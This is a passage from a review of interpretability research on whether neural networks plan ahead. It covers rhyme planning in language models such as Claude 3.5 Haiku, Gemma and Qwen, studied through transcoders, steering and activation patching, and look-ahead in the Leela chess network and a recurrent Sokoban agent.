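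Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained an eight-layer model on ordinary web text. They divided the preceding text into blocks of 16 tokens and measured which blocks and layers shared the most information with the decision about the next token. The latest layers and the most recent block shared the most, and most of that block's contribution came from its final token. This shows where a model keeps information about its next word, but not how far ahead it plans in prose. The evidence for planning further ahead comes entirely from small models trained only on path-finding.

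### From readable to used

A probe that passes the checks shows that a future output is decodable, which is the lowest rung on the ladder of claims. Mutual information can show the same thing, and the unused routes suggest that a model may represent more than one possible answer. Neither method can show causal use, because the results would be the same even if the later layers ignored the information. A researcher has to intervene on the activations to test whether the later layers use it.

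An intervention can greatly strengthen the evidence from probes, as it did for Othello-GPT, a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers used probes to recover the whole board from the network's activations, although nobody had shown it a board. Because the probes were nonlinear, they might have computed the position rather than read it from the network. But when the researchers edited the board in the activations, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

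## Does a planned word shape the words that come before it?

Researchers have tried to edit planned rhymes inside language models, much as others edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. Most of this work builds on the carrot couplet from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers also replaced the planned word, "rabbit", with another to see whether Claude would write a line that led up to the new word.

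### Finding "rabbit" in the activations

Lindsey and colleagues didn't look for a single "rabbit" neuron, because they expected most neurons to respond to several unrelated things. They used a transcoder, which imitates an MLP by means of features. Hanna and Ameisen, who used transcoders on open models, write the calculation as

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

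$\mathbf{h}$ is the MLP's input at one position, $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of features, and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}'$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $\mathbf{b}$ so that the estimate is accurate even though most features are zero on any given input. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction one feature adds to the activations. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens its direction makes more likely. For example, they label a feature "rabbit" if it is active in passages about rabbits and raises the score of "rabbit".

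Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which has 30 million features that can each contribute to the output of their own layer and later ones. This gave them a replacement model whose steps they could follow. The replacement doesn't match Claude exactly, so for each prompt they added a correction that nobody can interpret. They also copied Claude's attention patterns without explaining them.

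The researchers then drew an attribution graph, a map of how the features affected one another on this prompt. They started from the output "rabbit" and traced back to the features that raised its score, then to the features that activated those, and so on back to the words of the prompt. An algorithm removed the weak links, and the researchers grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues found the important features at the line break, although they had expected the model to improvise, combining features for the rhyme and the meaning at the last moment to produce "rabbit". Features at the word "it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features promoted another group, which the researchers labelled "say rabbit".

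The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successful cases. To test the hypothesis, they had to change the features in Claude itself.

### Swapping the planned word in Claude

The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features by pushing them below zero, and added a "green" feature from another poem. They applied this intervention at one token of the prompt at a time. It changed the last word of the second line only when applied at the line break.

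To test whether the plan affected earlier words, the researchers drew another graph for the word "like". The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude produced a transition that suited "habit" instead. They also sampled 500 rewrites of the whole line from Claude for each intervention, and its structure changed to fit the new ending.

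Researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when the injected word was "green" and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when it was "rabbit". In both lines, the earlier words lead up to the last one, as one would expect if the model writes toward a goal.

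Some other published successes are less convincing. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the line "who tried to be helpful and green" does little to prepare for "green". One of the "rabbit" injections produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word. The 70 percent figure is based only on how lines end, so it doesn't measure how well they lead up to the ending.

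The injections show what Claude does with a goal that a researcher supplies, but they don't show how often it sets one for itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the rest, or Claude may sometimes rhyme without planning. Outsiders can't rerun the experiment, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. (Researchers have since read the same couplet with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words.)

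### Cheaper ways to change a rhyme

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes days on an expensive processor even for a fairly small model. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used simple steering instead, which let them test 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To push the carrot couplet toward words like "night", one would collect many first lines that end in "-ight" and many that end in "-it", average the activations at the same position in each group, and take the difference:

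$$\mathbf{s} = 1.5\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{-it}}).$$

Maar and colleagues added $\mathbf{s}$ to the activations at one token and let the model write the second line. They did this for ten rhyming sounds, using 85 lines per sound to calculate the averages and 20 more to test them.

Activation patching needs less data. Ma and Rui applied it to 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended on different sounds, and sampled 20 completions from each pair for every layer they patched.

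With either method, the researcher has to choose where to intervene, such as at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it. If a change at the last word alters the rhyme, that is weak evidence of planning, because the change amounts to giving the model a different first line. If someone changed the end of the carrot line to "held it tight" and the model rhymed with "tight", that wouldn't show that it had planned. The line break has no sound of its own, so if a change there alters the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position and used it from there.

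Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme at the last word in every model, though less well in some of the models that rhymed worst. At the line break, steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui found a similar difference. The table shows how often the rhyme switched to the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the activations at one position in every layer.

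| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Ma and Rui also patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time. In the early layers, patching at the last word redirected the rhyme and patching at the line break had no effect. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect at the last word dropped sharply and the effect at the line break rose, peaking at 63 percent in layer 33. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff. By that depth the model has copied the rhyme to the line break, so it is too late to change the rhyme at the last word.

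They traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which all attend from the line break to the last word. Replacing only what these heads contributed at the line break gave the new rhyme in 46 percent of completions. A stricter version, which let through only the information the heads had taken from the last word, gave it in 57 percent, about 90 percent of the peak. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. These figures are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 percent between pairs. Steering, which Ma and Rui tested on far more prompts, gave the same overall result.

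The finding about Gemma 3 27B is fairly secure because two teams and two methods support it. The evidence for Gemma 2 9B comes from Maar and colleagues alone, since Ma and Rui didn't test any Gemma 2 model. Ma and Rui's patching results also provide little evidence about the rest of the line, because they included the line's first three words, such as "and hoped that", in their prompts and scored only the rhyme at the end.

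Even the two Gemma models don't depend on the line break alone. When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma 3 27B's attention to both the last word and the line break, it could no longer rhyme well. When they blocked only one of the two, it still rhymed well, though its lines led up to their rhymes best when nothing was blocked.

### The line break in small models

Researchers can easily mistake an effect on the next word for a plan, as results from the smallest models show. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) applied the suppress-and-inject test to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt was a poem whose third line ended in "about" and whose fourth line broke off after "And found a hidden passage". Suppressing features for words like "about" and injecting a feature for "around" raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46 percent, but only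 at the final token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

Jacopin at first presented this as a replication of the Claude result because both interventions worked at only one position. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin withdrew part of that claim. Jacopin's intervention worked just before the rhyme, where the model had only one word left to choose, and had no effect at the line break.

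In a follow-up study, Jacopin found that randomly chosen features also have most of their influence at the final token, although their effects are far smaller. One would therefore expect a spike there whether or not the model plans.

Jacopin then ended the prompt at the line break, so that the models had a whole fourth line to plan and write. When steered toward "around" at the line break, Gemma 2 2B began its line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, and it never did so without steering. The rhyme changed little. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". The features had pushed the model to write the word immediately, and their effect was gone by the end of the line.

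Jacopin got the same result in a test that didn't use features. The test patched Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break with those from a poem that was identical except for the last word of its third line. The next line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. The difference was not statistically significant, although the experiment was large enough to detect a true rate of about 1.4 percent. The activations at the two line breaks did differ, so they held some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

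This doesn't show that Gemma 2 2B never plans a rhyme. The patch left the last word of the third line untouched, so the model could have used it directly at any point in the fourth. Jacopin therefore claims only that the experiments did not recover a plan.

Nainani and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the same model and concluded that it improvised the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". One group of features that led to "habit" responded to sounds, and another responded to phrases about compulsion, such as "had to grab". Features for "habit" itself affected the output only at the last position.

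### Does the line lead up to its rhyme?

A model can be steered to a new rhyme without preparing for it, so the words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning than the rhyme itself. Maar and colleagues devised a simple way to test those words. In the carrot couplet, for example, the model would see only "His hunger was like a starving", without the first line or the final word. It would then have no earlier line to rhyme with. If it still tends to supply "rabbit" or another word with the right sound, the line itself must point toward that ending.

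In all 23 models, the lines pointed toward the right rhyme more often than expected by chance. When Maar and colleagues steered a model toward a new rhyme, its lines pointed toward that rhyme about as often as normal lines pointed toward their own. For example, Gemma 2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

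This is good evidence of backward planning. If a model chose its rhyme only at the last word, the earlier words would contain no clue to it, except perhaps through the topic. A first line about night could lead to a second line about light whatever the rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the first line stays the same, although the steering vector may carry some of the topic as well as the sound. But the test doesn't show how early the plan takes effect. "Golden" alone makes "light" a likely next word, so a model could pass the test by planning only one or two words ahead.

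Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model continue 985 first lines. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time, or about 80 percent if matching vowels counted. At the end of the first line, they turned down the features for the original rhyme and turned up those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, and some of the words before the rhyme also changed.

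To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models both versions of the second line, each without its last word, and kept steering toward the new rhyme. The models ended on the new rhyme about equally often with either version, so the line written under steering apparently prepared for it no better than the original line did.

Maar and colleagues' test should detect weaker preparation than Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, which pushed the model toward the new rhyme whatever words the second line contained. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so only the words of the second line could push it toward that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's results for larger models also leaned slightly in the direction that backward planning predicts, and the rule they used to find rhyme features missed some of those features.

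Their attribution graphs suggest why the preparation might be weak. One couplet began "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and Qwen3-14B added "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model started the second line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through, features marking the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line and copy features for the "-ayed" sound. The copied features stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

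Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads attended to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they strongly affected the output at only a few positions, usually toward the end. For four couplets, the researchers measured how much steering shifted the model's preference from the original continuation to the steered one at the point where the two diverged. Giving only these two heads their activations from the steered run reproduced 59 to 93 percent of that shift.

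So these models may begin a line fairly freely and turn to the rhyme near the end. In only a small minority of Qwen3-14B's couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific coming word, such as "night" just before the model wrote "in the night". They also added such features while the models continued 100 simple children's stories. The larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream", but even they rarely wrote a coherent text that both contained the word and led up to it.

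### Shorter plans in sentences and code

Backward planning is easier to show when the planned word determines a specific word before it, as "accountant" determines "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested how often each Qwen3 model used the right article. All the models got more than 80 percent of the "a" cases right, but only the 14B model did as well on "an". The two smallest models always used "a", which is much more common in English. In the task about dogs, some models correctly calculated that one dog was left but still made an agreement error, writing "there are 1 dog".

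When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned noun to zero, the models did worse on "an" and hardly changed on "a". When they multiplied the same features by five in cases where a model had failed, its performance on "an" improved greatly, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features had no such benefit. The smaller models therefore seem to have part of the mechanism, but too few planning features are active when they fail.

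The direction for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly, without any planning, because it happens to resemble the direction for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an". This is more consistent with the planned word influencing the choice of article than with a chance resemblance between directions.

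Maar and colleagues ran a related test with questions, steering models at the question mark, for instance from "elephant" toward "whale". All 23 models, including some with only a billion parameters, shifted from "an" toward "a" as well as from one animal to the other. This result is less specific than Hanna and Ameisen's. The steering used the average difference between two sets of questions, which can contain information about the article as well as the noun, so it may change both without the noun influencing the article.

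In code, plans can span a few more tokens. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 simple Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B could solve. Their procedure classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one task, the model had to rearrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Features pointing to "sort" were already active when it began its program with "digits". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model started with "max_num" instead, never sorted the list, and failed the tests. In another task, suppressing features for a "2" that came later in a formula made the model write an incorrect recursive program instead of the formula.

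These examples are suggestive but less controlled than the work on articles. Nainani and colleagues suppressed whole clusters, averaging about 50 features each, and some of those features also pointed to unrelated tokens. They also didn't replace "sort" with another goal to see whether the program would adapt.

The base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In some failures, it planned for the wrong token. On the formula task, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to an incorrect formula, and suppressing the minus-sign features restored the correct answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. However, the comparison covers only tasks that the tuned model could solve, and the planning tasks may simply have been harder.

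### Why the studies seem to disagree

Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as universal in models with a billion parameters or more, while Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in couplets even at 14 billion. They differ partly because they count different things as planning. In the carrot couplet, the model might write "His hunger was" without regard to the rhyme, look back at "grab it", settle on "rabbit", and then write "like a starving rabbit". That would be planning, but only a few words ahead. It might instead write "His hunger was like a starving" before looking back, which would be improvisation. In both cases the model stores the sound of "it" at the end of the first line, and changing it there would change the rhyme. An experiment that intervenes at the last word of that line and scores only the rhyme can't distinguish planning from improvisation.

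The same intervention can also give opposite results when it starts from different features. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a line that Claude had written. Jacopin searched for features whose directions raise the score of a rhyming word, so it isn't surprising that these features made the model say the word at once.

Results also vary with the strength of the intervention. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25 across Jacopin's combinations of model and transcoder. In one combination, injecting one feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, and injecting a different feature raised it 33,860-fold, but only to about 1 percent. Jacopin notes that Lindsey and colleagues did not report the strengths they used. A failed intervention at a single strength is therefore weak evidence, and even a large relative increase in probability can be too small to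 change what the model writes.

Position and method can interact too. In the earlier paper, Jacopin tried six methods without transcoders on Gemma 2 2B, including patching. None of them redirected the rhyme, and Jacopin concluded that such methods could not reveal planning. But the patching replaced activations at the final token of the prompt, after the model had received nearly the whole line. Maar and colleagues succeeded with plain averages at the end of the first line, which suggests that position was at least part of the problem.

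Size explains some of the remaining differences. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward and backward planning both improve with scale, and the models Jacopin studied are much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku is thought to be. But size can't fully explain why the line break's role differs between models. The line break has a causal role in Gemma 2 9B, and no one has detected such a role in the larger Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Ma and Rui don't establish what distinguishes Gemma-3-27B from the other models.

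Training may be part of the answer. During pretraining, a model that would have written "a accountant" receives the correct "an" from the text anyway, so failing to plan does little harm. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs may face more pressure to plan, because they have to continue from their own mistakes. Maar and colleagues did find stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

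### Which claims hold up

In models that rhyme reasonably well, the end of the first line contains information about the coming rhyme, and the models use it. This is the weakest claim but also the best supported, with evidence from probes, steering, patching and changes to individual features. However, much of the information about the rhyme is just the sound of a word the model has already read.

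There is also good evidence that an upcoming word can affect the word or two before it. In Qwen3-14B, this evidence comes from interventions with controls, and results from the regeneration test and the programming tasks support the same conclusion in other models. A model could produce all of these results without planning a whole line.

The line break is a planning site in some models and not in others. Steering and patching experiments both show planning there in Gemma 3 27B, but not in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Maar and colleagues found that steering Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B at the line break had effects on the words before the rhyme comparable to those of steering at the last word. These two models are the closest open counterparts to Claude, but the experiments changed the rhyme sound, not a particular word such as "rabbit".

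The claim that a model picks a specific word before starting a line and builds the line around it still depends on evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it further, researchers could extend the regeneration test by steering Gemma 3 27B at the line break, deleting the last two, three or four words of the new line, and checking whether the remaining words still favour the new ending. If even the opening words favoured it, the plan would have guided the line from the start.

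## Do game-playing networks look several moves ahead?

Planning is easier to check in chess and Sokoban than in verse, where many different lines could lead to the same rhyme. The rules of these games fix which moves are possible, and a computer can usually work out which ones succeed. A researcher who thinks a network has planned a certain move can therefore compare that plan with the best sequence of moves and with what the network does next.

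### Look-ahead without a search program

Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source chess engine with two parts. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses these suggestions to try out moves, replies and further replies. Programmers wrote the search program to look ahead.

The network can also play without the search program that tries out continuations. It then gives a probability for every legal move after a single forward pass on the current position. A slightly smaller Leela network has earned ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess this way, far above most amateurs. The network might rely on rules of thumb about the current position, for example that attacking two pieces at once with a knight is usually good. Or it might use look-ahead, meaning that its activations represent later moves and these representations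 help determine the present one. Its training could encourage look-ahead, since the network learned to imitate the search program's results.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) gave the first evidence of look-ahead inside a network built to play chess well rather than to study planning. The paper distinguishes look-ahead from search, in which a network would also compare different lines of play.

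### The square of a later move

Leela's network processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes tokens. It has 15 layers, with a separate list of activations for each square at each layer. Unlike in a language model, information can pass between any two squares in either direction.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded puzzles that a much smaller version of Leela could solve, because rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. From the rest, they kept the roughly 22,500 puzzles that the full network solved and in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count both players' moves, so the rook move is the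 third.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a second board with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the winning move. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's output but had little effect on the smaller network's. Then they copied the activations of one square at one layer from the changed board into a run on the original board.

In the knight puzzle, the changed square mattered most in the early layers and g6 mattered most in the late ones, as expected. In the middle layers, however, h4 became important, although no piece would move there until the third move. Jenner and colleagues measured these effects in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the winning first move. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's destination at layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13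 percent. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares not involved in the change or in the first or third move lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Blocking this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

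Other heads follow the movements of a particular piece, so a rook head connects squares that a rook could move between. When the third move would bring a rook to a square, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information that rook heads carried out of that square. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds of the winning first move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to compute what a rook would do on a square it hasn't reached yet, which a judgment of the current position alone can't easily explain.

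Finally, they trained a probe that received the first move's destination and predicted the third move's. After layer 12, it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The random network is an easy baseline to beat because its activations contain no knowledge of chess. A probe might also do well on a network that represented threats but never looked ahead, so the interventions are better evidence.

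These results apply to unusual positions. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent before the selection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the two moves landed on different squares.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes still predicted the seventh move's destination better than probes on a random network did, but their accuracy was low.

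The effect of the fifth move's square depended heavily on the type of position. It was strong when the opponent kept capturing on the square where the player had just moved, but almost absent when the fifth move went to the square where the opponent had just moved. The head in layer 12 responded to the same arrangements of squares whether they occurred early or late in the line. Cruz takes this as a sign of a general mechanism, but acknowledges that the results could also come from sophisticated pattern matching rather than planning.

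Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which it split its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so each first move's score seems to depend on what would follow it. But lowering the probability of one move automatically raises the others, so this isn't quite evidence that the network compares the lines directly.

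Probes could detect the opponent's moves, but patching the activations at the squares of those moves had no clear effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move worse.

### Correct moves that the network discards

Look-ahead doesn't always determine which move Leela plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at every layer into move probabilities. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output didn't, and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

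Signs of look-ahead also appeared in the puzzles Leela failed to solve. Patching the third move's destination had an unusually large effect, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. Leela's estimate of who was winning favoured the position after the correct move in 97 percent of cases. But the correct move usually began a sacrifice, and the network mostly played a quiet move instead.

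Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers shift toward safe play, so they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering probably did more than uncover answers the network had already found. Some of the gain may come from a general push toward attack, since puzzles tend to reward attacking moves.

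A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network didn't look ahead. Sandmann and colleagues mention similar cases in language models, where researchers can read a correct answer from the middle layers but the late layers replace it, for instance because the prompt contains false examples.

### Extra thinking steps in Sokoban

Leela's network chooses each move in a single forward pass. The Sokoban agent introduced in 2019 is recurrent, so it keeps its activations from one move to the next and continues updating them. Its three layers run three times before every move. Each layer is a grid that matches the board and updates each square's activations using those of neighbouring squares. The agent learned from rewards alone.

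Researchers can give a recurrent network extra thinking steps by showing it the same board repeatedly before letting it move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six such steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7 percent, with larger gains on harder levels. On the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

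The trained agent also apparently gave itself extra time to compute by walking in circles. It sometimes circled without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Giving it six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75 percent of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.

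But a benefit from extra time doesn't show what the agent computes. Information moves through the grid only one square at a time, so the network needs several rounds just to connect distant parts of the board. The benefit was also unrelated to how many positions a standard search program had to examine. Researchers have to decode the plan from the network's internal activity to find out whether extra time improves it.

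### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. For each square, one predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. The probes used only 32 numbers per square, but did far better than probes given the board itself.

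The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the arrows predicted what it later did more and more accurately. The extra time therefore improves something that looks like a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe could predict over 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance.

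To test whether the plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long route, pointing toward it. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. In the control, the added directions came from untrained probes.

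| Layer changed | Agent walks the long route | Control | Agent pushes the box along the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. In their examples, the arrows read from the activations also switched to the new route. This is the same goal-replacement test that is very difficult to carry out in verse.

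Bush and colleagues used simple levels they designed by hand. In difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the planned direction of a box at one square, which redirected the box 49 percent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they counted success in any alternative direction that didn't immediately get the box stuck. If they stopped intervening after imposing a poor plan, the agent usually found a better one and followed it.

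### How one plan forms and changes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. They could read the plan without a probe. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. A high number in a "push down" channel means that if a box reaches that square, the agent will push it down. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carry parts of the plan. Erasing what these had stored from the previous step reduced the success rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing it in the other 37 reduced the rate by 10.5 percent.

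They followed the channels through a level on a 20 by 20 board, four times the area of the boards used in training:

1. Activity appears next to the box and next to the target.
2. One partial route grows forward from the box, and another grows backward from the target.
3. The backward route reaches a junction, where it could continue straight or turn. The weights that extend a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so the straight option wins and suppresses the other.
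4. The route meets a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall.
5. The second wall produces negative activity. The weights that extend routes now carry this negative activity back along the dead end and erase it.
6. The straight option at the junction weakens, and the turn takes over. The new route grows until it meets the route coming from the box, which completes the plan.

To check the fifth step, the researchers forced the activity at the walls around the dead end to be positive. The network then kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this intervention at similar moments in 512 levels. It stopped the plan from fading in 85 percent of cases for the channels that store distant moves, and in 49 percent for the channels that store near-term moves.

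Bush and colleagues show the agent revising its plans for subtler reasons. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. Within a few rounds of computation, it switched to a longer route. Bush and colleagues chose such levels as illustrations, so these examples don't show how often the agent notices this kind of problem.

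### Stored patterns, value estimates or search

The Sokoban agent is unlikely to be relying on memorised positions instead of planning. It applies the same small set of weights at every square, and these weights can assemble routes on boards it never saw in training. Bush and colleagues found that the agent still formed plans when they added boxes, removed its character from the board, or blocked a route partway through a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more networks they had trained separately.

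Stored patterns are harder to rule out as an explanation for Leela. A pattern such as "sacrifice the knight here, then give mate with the rook there" would include the third move's square, so patching that square could affect the output even if the network had only recognised the pattern. Cruz also found differences between types of position, which one would expect from a collection of such patterns. However, the heads that follow particular pieces suggest something more flexible. Cruz proposes studying chess with slightly altered rules, which would be a good test because familiar patterns would sometimes give the wrong answer.

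Another possibility is that a network estimates the value of each available move and picks the move with the highest value. Such an estimate can reflect distant consequences without representing them, because training has taught the network which moves tend to lead to success. But this explanation wouldn't account for why the activations contain a route of 50 steps, or why changing that route changes the agent's behaviour.

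Even so, the route channels partly resemble value estimates. Positive activity spreads from targets, negative activity spreads from obstacles, and the network follows the route with the stronger activity. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether this strength reflects reward, which should be lower for longer routes because each step reduces it. They started the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network usually chooses short routes only because it completes them first.

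Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent didn't do this, since they couldn't find a value for each plan in its activations. The later work shows that the network represents alternative routes at the same time and eliminates those that fail. So the agent compares alternatives over several steps, which is the highest rung on the ladder of claims, but it compares them by whether they work and how soon they connect, not by their total reward. There is good evidence that Leela uses a later move's square, but less that it compares alternatives.

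### How far this carries over to language models

The Sokoban agent can return to an unfinished plan because its top layer feeds back into its bottom layer. An ordinary language model has no such feedback within a forward pass. Its top layer can pass a result back to the bottom only by writing a token, so the closest equivalent to the agent's thinking step is an extra token.

Leela looks ahead with only 15 layers, so a fixed number of layers doesn't rule out look-ahead. But Leela trained only on one game, with a board of constant size, and it learned from the results of a search program. Language models get no such concentrated training, and this difference may matter more than the number of layers.

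Xu and colleagues found similar evidence with star graphs. Language models they fine-tuned directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but the best models they fine-tuned on problems of at most five steps could solve some eight-step problems. The models had enough layers to trace longer routes, but they never learned the method from long routes alone. When Qwen2.5-7B failed on problems deeper than those it was trained on, 95 percent of its wrong answers were points on the correct branch, as if it had traced the route backward from the target and stopped too soon. The Sokoban agent trained on a mixture of easy and hard levels, which may have let it learn short plans first and then extend them.

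Researchers have also begun to look for multi-step plans in language models that act as agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes to predict the next moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a task with four possible moves. Using activations recorded before the model wrote its reasoning, the best probe predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing, and the next seven 3.8 percent of the time. Activations recorded after the reasoning gave better predictions of the next move but worse predictions of longer sequences.

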